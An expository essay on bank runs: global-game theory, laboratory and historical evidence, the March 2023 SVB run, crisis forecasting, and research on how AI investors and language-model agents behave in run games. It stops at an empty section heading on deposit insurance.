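Most runs hit weak banks, but they may still be panic runs. In the simple global game with a run threshold of 0.4, a bank with fundamentals θ of 0 or more would survive if its creditors stayed. Suppose there are 120 banks, with θ spread evenly from −0.2 to 1. Only the 60 weakest fail, so a researcher would find that fundamentals predict failure perfectly. Yet only the 20 banks with θ below 0 are beyond saving, and the other 40 fail because of panic runs.

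A better test holds the fundamentals fixed and checks whether depositors respond to what they expect others to do. This is difficult because depositors who withdraw at the same time may be reacting to the same news or learning from each other. Even if they withdraw because they fear that other withdrawals will damage the bank, they may only hasten the failure of a bank that was already insolvent, so researchers also need to know whether the bank would have repaid its depositors if everyone had stayed.

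### Depositors in the laboratory

Experimenters can fix the fundamentals and tell everyone what they are, as Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) did in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. Participants chose between a secure payment and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everyone knew the state that determined the payoffs, and in others each participant saw a private signal of it. Outcomes were about equally predictable in both, although they should have been harder to predict under common knowledge. Participants switched actions at a threshold, which was closer to the global-game solution when information was private and closer to the threshold that was best for the group when everyone knew the state.

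In *Bank Runs as Coordination Failures*, Garratt and Keister (2009) had participants decide whether to leave their money in a bank. Runs were rare when everyone knew how many depositors would need cash early, and frequent when that number was random. Participants were also more likely to withdraw if they had several opportunities. Libich and colleagues' theory suggests that second thoughts can prevent runs, but the two results are compatible because depositors in that theory can reverse a decision to withdraw as well as a decision to stay.

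Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2013) varied the share of depositors who had to keep their money in the bank for waiting to earn more than withdrawing. Groups avoided runs when that share was low and tended to run when it was high, while the outcome was hard to predict in between. Arifovic and Jiang (2019) later added an announcement that served as a sunspot, and found that it had the most influence where participants were most uncertain about what the others would do. These results suggest that a bank's risk of a run can be predicted from its payoffs better than the Diamond–Dybvig model implies. The outcome was indeterminate over only part of the range in which both a run and no run are equilibria.

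Experiments on contagion between banks have produced conflicting results. Brown, Trautmann and Vlahu (2017) let participants see withdrawals at another bank before making their own choice. Seeing these withdrawals made participants more likely to withdraw only when they knew that the two banks' fundamentals were linked, which suggests that they treated the withdrawals as information about their own bank. Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2014) found some contagion even between banks whose finances were independent.

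Most participants in such experiments are students playing for small sums, and they don't have to wonder whether a bank has hidden its losses. The experimenter also chooses the payoffs, so how often runs happen in the laboratory is a poor guide to how often they happen outside it. The finding most likely to apply to real runs is that people withdraw more readily when more of the others must stay for staying to pay off.

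### Leaving a mutual fund first

Mutual funds allow a similar comparison with real money. An open-end fund pays departing investors at that day's price, and the cost of selling assets to pay them falls largely on those who stay. Suppose 100 investors have 1 each in a fund, and selling its assets quickly costs 5% of their value. If 20 investors leave with 1 each, the fund has to sell assets worth 21.05, and the other 80 are left with 0.987 each. If 50 leave, those who stay are left with only 0.947 each. In a fund whose assets sell at full price, the remaining investors lose nothing.

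Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010) used this difference to look for complementarity in American equity funds. They found that investors withdrew more money after poor performance when a fund held illiquid assets, as Correia, Luck and Verner recount in *Bank Failures* (2026), a review of research on why banks fail. A bad year may be a worse sign for an illiquid fund, so these investors could have been reacting to the news and not to each other. But Chen and colleagues also found that the pattern disappeared in funds held mainly by large investors. Bad news should concern large investors as much as anyone, but they have less to gain from leaving first because they bear much of the cost of their own withdrawals.

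Goldstein, Jiang and Ng (2017) found similar behaviour in corporate bond funds, where outflows responded more strongly to poor performance when the funds' assets or the overall bond market were illiquid. However, Choi and colleagues (2020) found little evidence that withdrawals from bond funds depressed bond prices after accounting for news about the issuers. Complementarity among investors can therefore exist without causing a fire sale. An ordinary mutual fund also cannot fail as a bank does, because its investors own shares whose value falls with its assets, while bank depositors are owed a fixed sum.

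Studies of banks provide comparable evidence. According to the same review, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that uninsured deposits at American banks responded more to poor performance when the liquidity of a bank's assets and debts was more mismatched. Artavanis and colleagues (2022) studied individual Greek depositors around a shock to government policy during the debt crisis of 2014–15. They attributed two-thirds of withdrawals to worsening fundamentals and the rest to strategic complementarities. On that estimate, each euro withdrawn because of fundamentals led to another 50 cents of withdrawals, a multiplier of 1.5. This amplification is substantial, but the estimate comes from a single episode and does not necessarily mean that any bank would have survived without the amplification.

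### A "perfectly good bank"

About 9,000 American banks failed in the Great Depression. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that self-justifying runs brought down many banks that were illiquid but solvent. Their best-known case was the Bank of the United States, which Friedman later called a "perfectly good bank". When it closed in December 1930, it was the largest American bank ever to have failed.

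Other scholars have disputed this. The bank had expanded rapidly in the 1920s, lent heavily on property in a falling market, and used fraud to conceal its weaknesses. Examiners knew of these problems well before it closed.

Gorton (1988) questioned the idea that panics are random, finding that in the decades before the Federal Reserve opened, they tended to follow economic news that gave depositors reason to doubt their banks. Calomiris and Mason (2003) examined individual banks in the Depression and found that most of those that failed already had visible weaknesses, so panics mainly hastened their failure. In an earlier study of the Chicago panic of June 1932, they found that depositors ran on both solvent and insolvent banks, but only insolvent ones failed.

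*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner 2025, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) extended this work to about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. Failing banks typically had rising losses, shrinking capital and a growing reliance on expensive borrowing for years beforehand. In data from before federal deposit insurance, a simple model using published accounts ranked a bank that failed within a year as riskier than one that did not in 86% of comparisons. The combined forecasts for individual banks accounted for 40% of the variation in the national failure rate. Runs were common in those years, and failing banks lost 14% of their deposits on average just before they closed, but failures with runs were about as predictable as failures without them.

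The 120 banks in the global game show why predictability alone doesn't rule out panic runs. But predictability is evidence against the theory's assumption that depositors act at once on what they know. A bank among the worst 5% on both solvency and reliance on expensive borrowing had more than a 25% chance of failing within three years. Attentive depositors without insurance would not have left their money there. Correia and colleagues conclude that many depositors were "sleepy", and that runs often came later than theory predicts, when the bank was already insolvent.

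Sleepy depositors also weaken complementarity. If enough of them never withdraw, a bank can pay everyone else from its cash, so an alert depositor has less reason to fear withdrawals by others. Koh and colleagues suggest that their result on the speed of learning may reconcile the two sides, since slow learning fits the solvency view and fast learning fits the panic view.

### What failed banks' assets were worth

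To judge whether failed national banks had been solvent, Correia and colleagues examined how much receivers, the officials who wound them up, collected from the banks' assets. Between 1865 and 1934, receivers recovered 75% of creditors' claims on average, and 72% at banks that had lost more than 7.5% of their deposits just before closing.

These figures alone don't show whether a bank was solvent before it closed, because closure can destroy part of a bank's value. A receiver, for example, may be worse than the banker at collecting loans. If closure destroys 20% of the value, a bank whose creditors recovered 75% could otherwise have paid them about 94%, so it was already insolvent. A bank whose creditors recovered 80% could have just paid them in full.

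| Value destroyed by closing a bank | Runs on solvent banks, as a share of all failures | As a share of failures with a run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | about 14% |
| 20% | 22% | about 40% |
| 30% | about 33% | about 57% |

The 8% and 22% are Correia and colleagues' estimates for failures before federal deposit insurance. The other shares are rough calculations from the recoveries they report. Their estimates can make panic runs seem rarer than they were, because the total includes many banks that failed without a run.

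They regard 20% as an extreme assumption. However, Jackson and Pernoud cite estimates that around 20% to 30% of assets are lost in a default. If the loss was 30%, more than half of the failures with runs could have been panic runs. The loss was probably lower for these banks, because receivers needed a court order to sell assets and usually collected them over several years, which avoided fire sales. But creditors had to wait for their money, so a recovery of 80% several years later was worth less than 80% at once.

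Examiners at the time also mostly blamed bad assets. In their reports on more than 2,000 failures, mostly before 1929, they named runs or illiquidity as the cause in fewer than 20. When a bank closed, they rated only 36% of its assets as good on average, and the amounts receivers later collected supported those ratings.

The best reply from Friedman and Schwartz's side is that one bank's fundamentals depend on what happens to the others. If runs elsewhere force fire sales or cut off credit to a bank's borrowers, its assets lose value. It then looks insolvent in the receiver's accounts, even though it might have survived if depositors throughout the country had kept their deposits in place. The calculation above estimates what would have happened if that one bank had not failed, rather than if there had been no panic.

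This reply is strongest for the Depression. Correia and colleagues report that more banks failed at its height than their earlier weaknesses can explain, and that illiquidity played a larger role than in most other periods, according to Federal Reserve records. They also describe a natural experiment that Richardson and Troost (2009) studied, in which the Atlanta Federal Reserve lent generously to troubled banks while the St. Louis Federal Reserve was more reluctant. Significantly fewer banks suspended payments in Atlanta's territory, especially during the panic of 1930, and its economy recovered faster. If every troubled bank had been hopelessly insolvent, loans would have made little lasting difference. But those who emphasize insolvency can answer that providing cash only helps so much. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2021) found that banking crises led to severe falls in credit and output even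 without a panic.

### Runs on false news

Studies of failed banks leave out runs that banks survived. To find these, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search hundreds of millions of newspaper articles and identified 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. A run raised a national bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points. The effect was 59 points for the weakest tenth of banks and about 10 for the strongest tenth.

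Most runs did not end in bank failure. This fits poorly with the Diamond–Dybvig model and the standard global game, because in both a run brings the bank down. Real banks stopped runs in several ways. Some paid everyone who asked or made a show of bringing in truckloads of cash. Others raised money from their owners or borrowed from other banks. In 28% of the runs they survived, banks closed temporarily, often while examiners checked their books. These suspensions ended runs that were already under way, whereas in the Diamond–Dybvig model the threat of suspension prevents a run, so the bank never has to suspend.

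The 53 runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion come closest to a test with fixed fundamentals. In one case, newspapers wrongly reported that the First National Bank of Minneapolis had closed, confusing it with a bank in Memphis. In another, a crowd gathered at a Los Angeles bank in 1910 to see a famous boxer deposit his money, and other people mistook the crowd for a run.

These cases leave little doubt that sound banks can suffer runs, but they are weaker evidence about why depositors join a run. Depositors who saw the crowd in Los Angeles may have feared that the withdrawals would make the bank fail, or assumed that the people in it knew of a problem at the bank. Depositors in Minneapolis had read that the bank was closed.

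Only 11% of these runs, about six, ended in bank failure, compared with 40% of other runs. The banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. This is strong evidence against the idea that a rumour can easily destroy a healthy bank. The sample is small, though, and newspapers may have been more likely to call a rumour false if the bank had survived.

Even when a bank survived a run of any kind, its deposits and loans shrank by about 7% of its earlier assets, and the loss lasted more than four years. Most of the damage was again at weak banks, while the effects on strong ones were small and statistically insignificant.

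Some creditors are better than others at telling these cases apart. Iyer, Puri and Ryan (2016) compared two runs in India. Informed depositors led the run when there was real doubt about solvency, but left their money in the bank when the cause was a rumour. In the German crisis of 1931, most banks lost deposits, but other banks withdrew their money almost only from those about to fail. Other depositors react to what people around them do. Libich and colleagues describe a Turkish run in 2001 that lasted several months, in which many people withdrew only after they saw others do it, and many later brought their money back.

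### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to the Richmond Fed's *Bank Failures*, and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, those bonds lost value. SVB's annual report for 2022 shows that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, and that its total equity was about $16 billion.

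In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) withdrew around $42 billion in a single day. SVB and Signature Bank each lost half their deposits in three business days, according to a study by the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) described in Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*. By comparison, Continental Illinois lost 30% of its funding over ten days in 1984. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* ranks that run as the most severe of those it lists from before 2022.

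Insurance covered few of these deposits, and a small number of customers held a large share of them. American Banker gives the FDIC's figures:

| Bank | Uninsured share of deposits | Share held by the top 0.5% of depositors |
|---|---|---|
| SVB | 94% | 39% |
| Signature | 76% | 62% |
| First Republic | 74% | 50% |

The largest depositors were the most likely to run, while fully insured ones generally did not, as Banking Dive reports from the same study. Insurance removes both the worry about what other depositors will do and the worry about the bank's losses, so comparing the two groups can't show whether a coordination problem or the losses drove the run.

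Comparing banks is more informative. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner used confidential records of payments between American banks in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024). They counted a run when a bank's net outflow on any day between 9 and 14 March exceeded its usual level by more than five standard deviations. Of the 624 banks they compared, 22 had a run, but only SVB and Signature failed in those days.

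On average, banks with runs had less capital and cash than the others, and more uninsured deposits held by fewer depositors. Yet many equally weak banks had no run. Of the 602 banks without a run, 185 were in the worst tenth of banks on at least one of four measures: cash, capital, uninsured deposits and losses on bonds held to maturity. Even the weakest of them had no unusual outflows. Nine of the 22 banks with runs were not in the worst tenth on any of these measures. Using all the balance-sheet information together, the researchers predicted an average run probability of only 10.9% for the banks that had runs, against 3.3% for the rest.

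The 2024 version calls the unexplained part largely a sunspot outcome, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Quarterly accounts don't show whether a bank's customers worked in the same industry, talked to one another, or already had accounts elsewhere. Any of these could determine where a run starts. Cipriani and colleagues are more careful in the June 2026 revision, where they write of "both fundamental and non-fundamental drivers".

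The best evidence for coordination is the role of public signals. Eighteen of the 22 banks with runs had publicly traded shares. About 7.6% of traded banks had a run, compared with 1% of the others, and most of this gap remained after Cipriani and colleagues controlled for balance sheet differences. This fits Angeletos and Werning's theory, in which a closely watched price can bring back multiple equilibria. The timing of the runs also suggests coordination. On Friday 10 March, banks with runs sent about 90% of the day's payments by value after noon, when news of SVB's closure had just come out. Nineteen banks had a run the following Monday, even after the authorities had guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature.

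But a public signal can also carry real information. Depositors may infer from a falling share price that investors have found losses, and SVB's closure was bad news about any bank with similar bonds. Share prices were an imperfect guide to withdrawals. Of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% over the four days, only nine had a run.

Cookson and colleagues (2023) studied another signal, posts on Twitter. Banks with more exposure to Twitter had lower share returns in March 2023, and their share prices moved with negative tweets during the day. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, take this as evidence that social media can amplify and coordinate a run, though not create one out of nothing. That reading is reasonable, but Cookson and colleagues mainly measured share prices, and investors can sell shares without any depositor leaving. Banks discussed on Twitter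 may also have more customers in technology, who were under strain for other reasons. It is also hard to tell whether a tweet informed depositors of SVB's losses or of other people leaving.

Concentrated holdings can have opposite effects in mutual funds and banks. In Chen and colleagues' study of mutual funds, fragility disappeared when large investors held most of the shares. In March 2023, however, banks whose uninsured deposits were more concentrated were more likely to have a run. A large fund investor who leaves bears part of the loss through a lower price, while a large depositor who withdraws in time receives the full amount, and her withdrawal alone may use up much of the bank's cash.

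SVB ranked around the top 10% of banks for losses on its assets, and many banks with comparable losses survived. It was more unusual in its uninsured deposits, for which it ranked in the top 1%. This doesn't mean SVB was solvent, because solvency after a rise in interest rates depends partly on what depositors do.

Suppose a bank has 100 in ten-year bonds that pay 2% a year, funded by 90 of deposits and 10 of equity. Market interest rates rise to 5%, so the bonds would now sell for about 77. If depositors stay and accept 1%, the bank earns 2 a year, pays them 0.9, and gets its 100 back when the bonds mature. If they leave, it has to sell the bonds for 77 and can't repay the 90. If they stay but demand 5%, the bank loses 2.5 a year and uses up its equity in four years.

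This bank is solvent only as long as its depositors stay and accept a low rate. A depositor has good reason to move her money for a better return even if she is sure that everyone else will stay, and doing so would not be a panic. But she has more reason to hurry if she thinks others are about to leave. Whether a run on a bank like SVB counts as a panic therefore depends partly on the interest rate that depositors would have accepted if they had stayed.

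## What can be forecast, and whether AI changes it

In February 2023 a supervisor with SVB's accounts could have seen that the bank was vulnerable to a run. Estimating the probability of a run that year would have been much harder, and nothing in the accounts indicated that it would happen on 9 March. Vulnerability depends mainly on the balance sheet. In the simple run game, a bank fails if the share of creditors who run exceeds its fundamentals, θ, so every bank with θ between 0 and 1 would survive if its creditors stayed and fail if they all ran. A forecaster also has to know how creditors decide whether to run to estimate the probability of a run, and what will change their minds and when to predict its date.

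### From a range to a number

Suppose θ for the whole banking system is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If everyone can observe θ, a crisis and no crisis are both equilibria whenever θ is below 1, which is half the time. In those cases creditors might always run or always stay, so the theory only narrows the chance of a crisis to between 0 and 50%. A global game in which creditors run when θ is below 0.4 gives a single probability, 20%.

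That precision comes from extra assumptions, and the figure moves when they do:

| Assumptions | Multiple equilibria | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| θ between 0 and 2, threshold 0.4 | 0 to 50% | 20% |
| θ between 0 and 2, threshold 0.3 | 0 to 50% | 15% |
| θ between 0 and 2, threshold 0.5 | 0 to 50% | 25% |
| θ between 0.3 and 1.7, threshold 0.4 | 0 to 50% | 7% |

The threshold is *c*/*b*, the cost of staying divided by the reward for staying with a bank that survives, so the forecaster has to know both. She also has to know how θ varies. In the last row, θ still averages 1, but excluding very weak states cuts the forecast by two-thirds.

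The forecast is a single figure only if creditors also think θ could be below 0, even with a probability too small to affect the table, and learn mainly from private sources. Otherwise there can again be several equilibria, and the forecast can widen to almost the whole range. Cycles of debt between banks can also widen it.

Even a correct probability is little help in predicting when a crisis will happen. If the chance of a crisis is 20% every year, the average wait is five years, but there is a one-in-three chance that five years will pass without one. Knowing the threshold helps only if someone can measure θ accurately. If the threshold is 0.4, a supervisor who estimates θ at 0.45, with a standard error of 0.1, should think there is a 31% chance that θ is already below it.

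### Estimates and alarms

In *Deposit Competition and Financial Fragility*, Egan, Hortaçsu and Matvos (2017) used a model that allows multiple equilibria and estimated how depositors at large American banks behave. Uninsured deposits fell when a bank's financial distress rose, while insured deposits did not. Losing deposits can in turn make a bank more likely to fail, and runs depend on this feedback. When they calibrated the banks' side of the model, it had several equilibria, some of which resembled bank runs.

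Such a model can describe the bad outcomes and compare policies without assigning a probability to each equilibrium. Results from one such model suggested that a capital requirement below 18% could leave the banking system significantly unstable, though that figure depends on the calibration.

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) looks for warning signs in data from many countries since the Second World War, without using a model of expectations. When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over the previous three years, in either the business or the household sector, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither had grown unusually fast.

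This is strong evidence that crises don't strike at random. It doesn't show how they start, because a credit boom might push fundamentals below a run threshold or merely leave banks exposed to a sunspot. It also doesn't show when a crisis will start. A 40% chance over three years, spread evenly, is about 16% in any one year and 1.4% in any one month.

Newer systems use machine learning. In *Answering the Queen*, Fouliard, Howell and colleagues (2021) combined many forecasting models and predicted systemic crises three years ahead, usually with a high ratio of correct signals to false ones. But because crises are rare, most alarms can be false even when the system is accurate. Suppose a crisis follows 4% of years, and an alarm sounds before 80% of crises but also in 20% of the other years. In 1,000 years of data pooled across countries, it sounds correctly 32 times and falsely 192 times, so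 only one alarm in seven precedes a crisis. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise the share of correct alarms to 40%.

The results for individual banks have the same weakness. Correia and colleagues' model ranks banks well enough to help decide where to send examiners, but when Cipriani and colleagues used balance sheets to estimate the probability of a run, it was low even for the banks that had one in March 2023.

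### Simulated depositors

Researchers can also study timing by simulating a run step by step. Rajan and Ruaño modelled three banks, based on SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. In every round, depositors see the bank's condition, how many people withdrew in the previous round, and posts from their contacts. In the full version, a language model decides whether each depositor withdraws.

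The study ran its simulation 4,900 times, with 20 random starts for each of 245 combinations of settings. One setting, the spillover rate, controls how strongly news of SVB's distress affects First Republic's depositors. The study reports a tipping point near a rate of 0.10, below which First Republic usually survives and above which it usually fails.

That point looks less sharp in their own figures. First Republic failed in 65% of runs with no spillover but with the other links between the banks at their calibrated strength. At a spillover rate of 0.15, it failed in 35% to 55% of runs, depending on the other settings. At 0.30, it failed in 80% to 100% of runs across most settings. More spillover probably makes contagion more likely in this model, but with 20 runs per setting, the location of any tipping point is uncertain.

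The researchers validated the language model by giving it the first-round choices from a laboratory experiment with one fragile, high-return bank and one safer bank. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model's choices shifted towards the safer one, and it withdrew early mainly when vulnerability was high. The experiment's human participants had made similar choices, though theirs varied more. This is a reasonable check of whether the model responds to incentives in the right direction, but it doesn't test how people respond to their contacts' posts, which the contagion depends on.

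Some of the complementarity also came from the instructions, which told depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if many others had just done so. It isn't clear from the paper whether the language model made the decisions in all 4,900 runs. That may not matter much, since depositors following a simple formula produced a tipping point in about the same place. The tipping point seems to depend mostly on the network and the rules for the banks.

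Rajan and Ruaño also argue that their simulation fits SVB better than a global game, which they say predicts that over 99% of depositors would withdraw. But their formula implies that almost nobody would, because depositors withdraw only if their signals are below 0.251, and they put SVB's fundamentals at 0.93 with small signal errors.

Simulations of this sort may be better for comparing responses to a run than for predicting when one will happen. *Bank Run, Interrupted* first checks a language model's answers against human ones, then shows a viral panic post to depositors simulated by the model and varies the bank's message to them.

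### When a forecast becomes news

Once an authority publishes a forecast, creditors can treat it as a public signal. A bank with a θ of 0.5 and a run threshold of 0.4 would survive if creditors relied on private information. But if the authority mistakenly reports the bank's θ as 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.59, as in the earlier example, and the bank fails. Anyone checking the authority's record later would count the mistaken report as a correct warning.

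A good warning can look like a false alarm if it prompts a bank to raise capital and so prevents a run. A published forecast's track record is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy. Greenwood and colleagues could test their warning signs on past crises partly because creditors at the time didn't have those results. If creditors began to act on the same signs, the 40% figure might no longer hold.

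When two equilibria are possible, an authority could forecast either one and be right if everyone believed it. More realistically, many banks might buy similar warning systems. Danielsson (2026), in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the usual trade-off between false alarms and missed crises, and adds that lower thresholds for action can make institutions leave at the same time. A false alarm that is only a nuisance at one bank could start a fire sale if fifty banks received it.

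### Sharper signals, common signals and speed

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, add AI to the simple run game by having some investors rely on it while the rest decide for themselves. They consider three ways AI might differ from people.

AI may give investors more accurate private signals. This would make runs more abrupt but leave the threshold, *c*/*b*, unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the signals' accuracy. With a threshold of 0.4 and signal errors of up to 0.05, 30% of investors run when θ is 0.41 and 70% run when it is 0.37. If the errors are a tenth as large, nobody runs at 0.41 and everybody runs at 0.37. Crises would be no more likely, but a forecaster who watches for partial withdrawals would get much less warning.

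AI systems may also rely on the same data and similar models, so that investors have more information in common. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this can bring back multiple equilibria, which they attribute to a rise in private errors relative to public ones. Under Angeletos and Werning's condition, though, multiple equilibria can appear even if that ratio stays the same. Suppose private errors have a standard deviation of 0.08 and public errors one of 0.2. There is then only one equilibrium, because private errors are below the limit of 0.10 above which others appear. If AI halves both kinds of error, the limit falls to 0.025 but private errors fall only to 0.04, so there can be several equilibria. The outcome is then harder to predict, even though everyone's information is more accurate and no more similar than before.

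The third difference is speed. A human who tries to run gets out with probability *p*, while an AI investor always does. Anyone who fails to get out is in the same position as someone who stayed. If the AI share is μ and everyone runs, the share of investors who get out is (1 − μ)*p* + μ. The marginal investor thinks every share of would-be runners equally likely, so the actual outflow is equally likely to be anything between zero and that maximum. The threshold shrinks in proportion:

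θ\* = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

With *c*/*b* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.5, and θ again between 0 and 2, the results are:

| AI share | Largest possible outflow | Run threshold | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.3 | 15% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.4 | 20% |

So AI doubles the chance of a crisis in this example, but nothing in the formula is specific to AI. A banking app that raised a human's chance of getting out from 0.5 to 0.75 would also raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3. The highest value, 0.4, is the threshold in the ordinary game, where everyone who runs gets out. Crises were less likely when humans were slow to get out, and faster technology of any kind removes that protection.

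The game is also static, with all investors choosing once, at the same moment, so nobody can act before anyone else. Danielsson and Uthemann describe AI investors racing to leave before humans, and expect crises that once took days or weeks to unfold in minutes or hours. They may be right, but their equations don't include who leaves first or how long a crisis takes. A race might lower *p*, because the AI investors would take the cash first. If *p* fell to 0.25 when half the investors used AI, the threshold would be 0.25 instead of 0.3.

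Koh and colleagues' model, in which depositors respond to what happened in the previous period, suggests a different effect. A bank with a θ of 0.6 recovers from a scare if depositors learn slowly, but the run continues if they learn quickly. The reverse holds for a weaker bank with a θ of 0.4. If 70% of its depositors stayed last period, staying now pays 1.1 against 1 for withdrawing, so fast learners stay, whereas slow learners eventually leave. If AI speeds up learning, both panic and confidence could last longer. A forecaster would then need to know how creditors had been behaving as well as the bank's fundamentals.

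We can partly measure how far banks share the same AI. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) cites Bank of England figures that the top three outside providers supplied 44% of the third-party AI models used by British financial firms in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. It also reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, named market correlations as one of four AI-related vulnerabilities in 2024. A scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board included uniform models and speed in its own list in 2025. These warnings are sensible, but a bank can use AI to answer customers' questions without handing over its decisions about when to run.

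### AI agents in run games

Two recent sets of experiments let AI agents make those decisions. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, models a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can redeem early. Redemptions force costly sales, so they are strategic complements. At the chosen costs, everyone should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.77. Both outcomes are equilibria between those values.

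The study compared two kinds of AI investors. One group consisted of Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of each action's payoff. The other consisted of 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1, a language model that received a description of the game and reasoned about it.

| What investors face | Q-learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known θ | All redeem below about 0.56, none above | Split between 0.5 and 0.77 |
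| Known θ, but the fund may default | Redeem at almost every θ | Almost unchanged |
| Private signals, small errors | Close to the global-game threshold | Close to the threshold |
| Private signals, larger errors | Redeem too often | Close to the threshold |

The possibility of default shouldn't matter to these investors, because it leaves the expected return unchanged. But a Q-learning program that stays and gets nothing lowers its estimate of what staying pays. Once that estimate falls below the certain payment for redeeming, the program seldom tries staying again, so the low estimate is rarely corrected. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect. Above 0.77, staying pays more whatever the others do, so these redemptions are not a coordination failure, and a forecaster relying on the theory would miss them.

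The language model's results fit poorly with the idea that shared models will make everyone act alike. When θ was known, identical copies with identical instructions disagreed. Some expected the others to choose the better outcome and stayed, while others guarded against the worst case and redeemed. When the copies instead received slightly different private signals, they all reasoned in the same way, using a threshold. The results matched theory less closely in the one round that Anand and colleagues describe in detail. At a θ of 0.55, 16 of the 30 copies redeemed, while their formula predicts 21 or 22 on average.

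The investors' instructions also included the exact payoff formula, an advantage real investors lack. None of these settings combined private signals with a public one, the combination that worries Danielsson and Uthemann.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven newer language models in a bank run that lasts up to 12 rounds. Fifteen depositors can each withdraw 1 or wait for 1.114, and the bank fails if they withdraw about 57% of deposits. The bank failed in 77% of games. It failed in all five games with each of four models, but survived all five with DeepSeek's. When the DeepSeek model played creditors deciding whether to renew a loan, the borrower defaulted every time. With only five games for each combination, a model whose bank always failed could still have a true survival rate of up to 43%.

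The design lets small withdrawal probabilities add up to a bank failure. Each depositor reports a probability of withdrawing, a computer uses it to decide at random whether they withdraw, and anyone who withdraws cannot return. A depositor who reports only 7% in every round has a 58% chance of leaving by the end, so a group of such depositors would bring down the bank on average. The agents couldn't allow for this because they weren't told how many rounds there would be. The reported probabilities also climbed towards 53% as the games went on, which does look like a run, so the design is only part of the explanation.

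Letting depositors form coalitions cut the failure rate to 26%. Part of the drop was mechanical, because members couldn't withdraw without long notice, and once 43% of deposits are locked in, too little remains to make the bank fail. But depositors outside the coalitions also stayed calmer, reporting probabilities of around 20%.

In every game, all the depositors used the same model. A real market would contain several models and many people, and its behavior can't be forecast by averaging these results, because each agent's best response depends on the mixture. The evidence on whether AI agents copy one another is divided. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In other studies, similar prompts produced correlated trading, and models repeated analysts'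 ratings they had been shown. No one has tested which tendency would dominate in live markets.

### The missing data on authorities

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that AI will help much in predicting crises, mainly because it learns from patterns in past data, while each crisis unfolds in its own way. The outcome also depends on how the authorities and others respond, which can't be learned from past data. Officials keep their intentions vague, senior people change jobs, and those in charge don't know what they will do until they face the details. AI therefore earns trust by performing well in normal times but is least reliable in a crisis, when the stakes are highest. Danielsson repeats the argument in his 2026 slides and states flatly that AI will not end financial crises.

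The argument is right about what the data lack, but human forecasters lack the same information, so it doesn't show that AI is at a disadvantage. It also applies best to systems that only extrapolate from past crises. The language models in Anand and colleagues' experiments worked out a threshold from a description of the game, without a history of runs. A model could reason about a central bank's incentives in the same way. But no forecaster can observe a decision the central bank hasn't yet made, and in Farhi and Tirole's theory the risks banks take depend on their guess about that decision.

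An authority could remove some of this uncertainty by committing in advance to a response. Danielsson and Uthemann propose central bank lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a set amount. If investors know that prices can't fall further, they have less reason to join a run that would be profitable only after a bigger fall. The lending would also start as quickly as AI systems act. Danielsson argues that this speed matters because an AI is more likely to run if it predicts no timely help.

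They also want authorities to develop their own AI and keep a register of the systems that banks use. The authority's AI would query the banks' AI about how they would respond to a shock or a policy, combine the answers, send the result back and repeat the query. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, in two rounds, and AI could run many more. But a bank has reason to give reassuring answers, just as a creditor about to withdraw has reason to promise to stay. Sending the combined answers back would also give every bank the same information, which could create the kind of public signal that makes a coordinated run possible.

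Since authorities are unlikely to build the most advanced systems themselves, Danielsson and Uthemann expect them to work with private firms. They also suggest that banks train models jointly without revealing their data. Both ideas could make models more alike, which is the problem they warn about. Danielsson acknowledges part of this problem in later slides, where he says that an authority that uses the same few models as the banks has the same blind spots and may take the banks' agreement as evidence that all is well.

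Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest that circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall in prices, could slow AI systems down and curb excessive redemptions. But Danielsson and Uthemann think that AI might anticipate a halt and get around it by trading in other markets.

Automatic lending can prevent a run, but it can also encourage the risks that make it necessary. In the earlier example with a hundred banks, a guaranteed rescue would lead every bank to take the shared risk, which would make the crisis easier to forecast.

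## How regulation changes the game

Automatic lending is one of several ways to change what creditors expect to gain by running. Deposit insurance can remove the equilibrium in which everyone runs. Capital rules, cash requirements and emergency loans usually leave a run possible but lower the run threshold, so fewer banks fall below it. Pricing rules for investment funds weaken the complementarity itself, because investors who leave no longer hurt those who stay.

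### Insuring deposits

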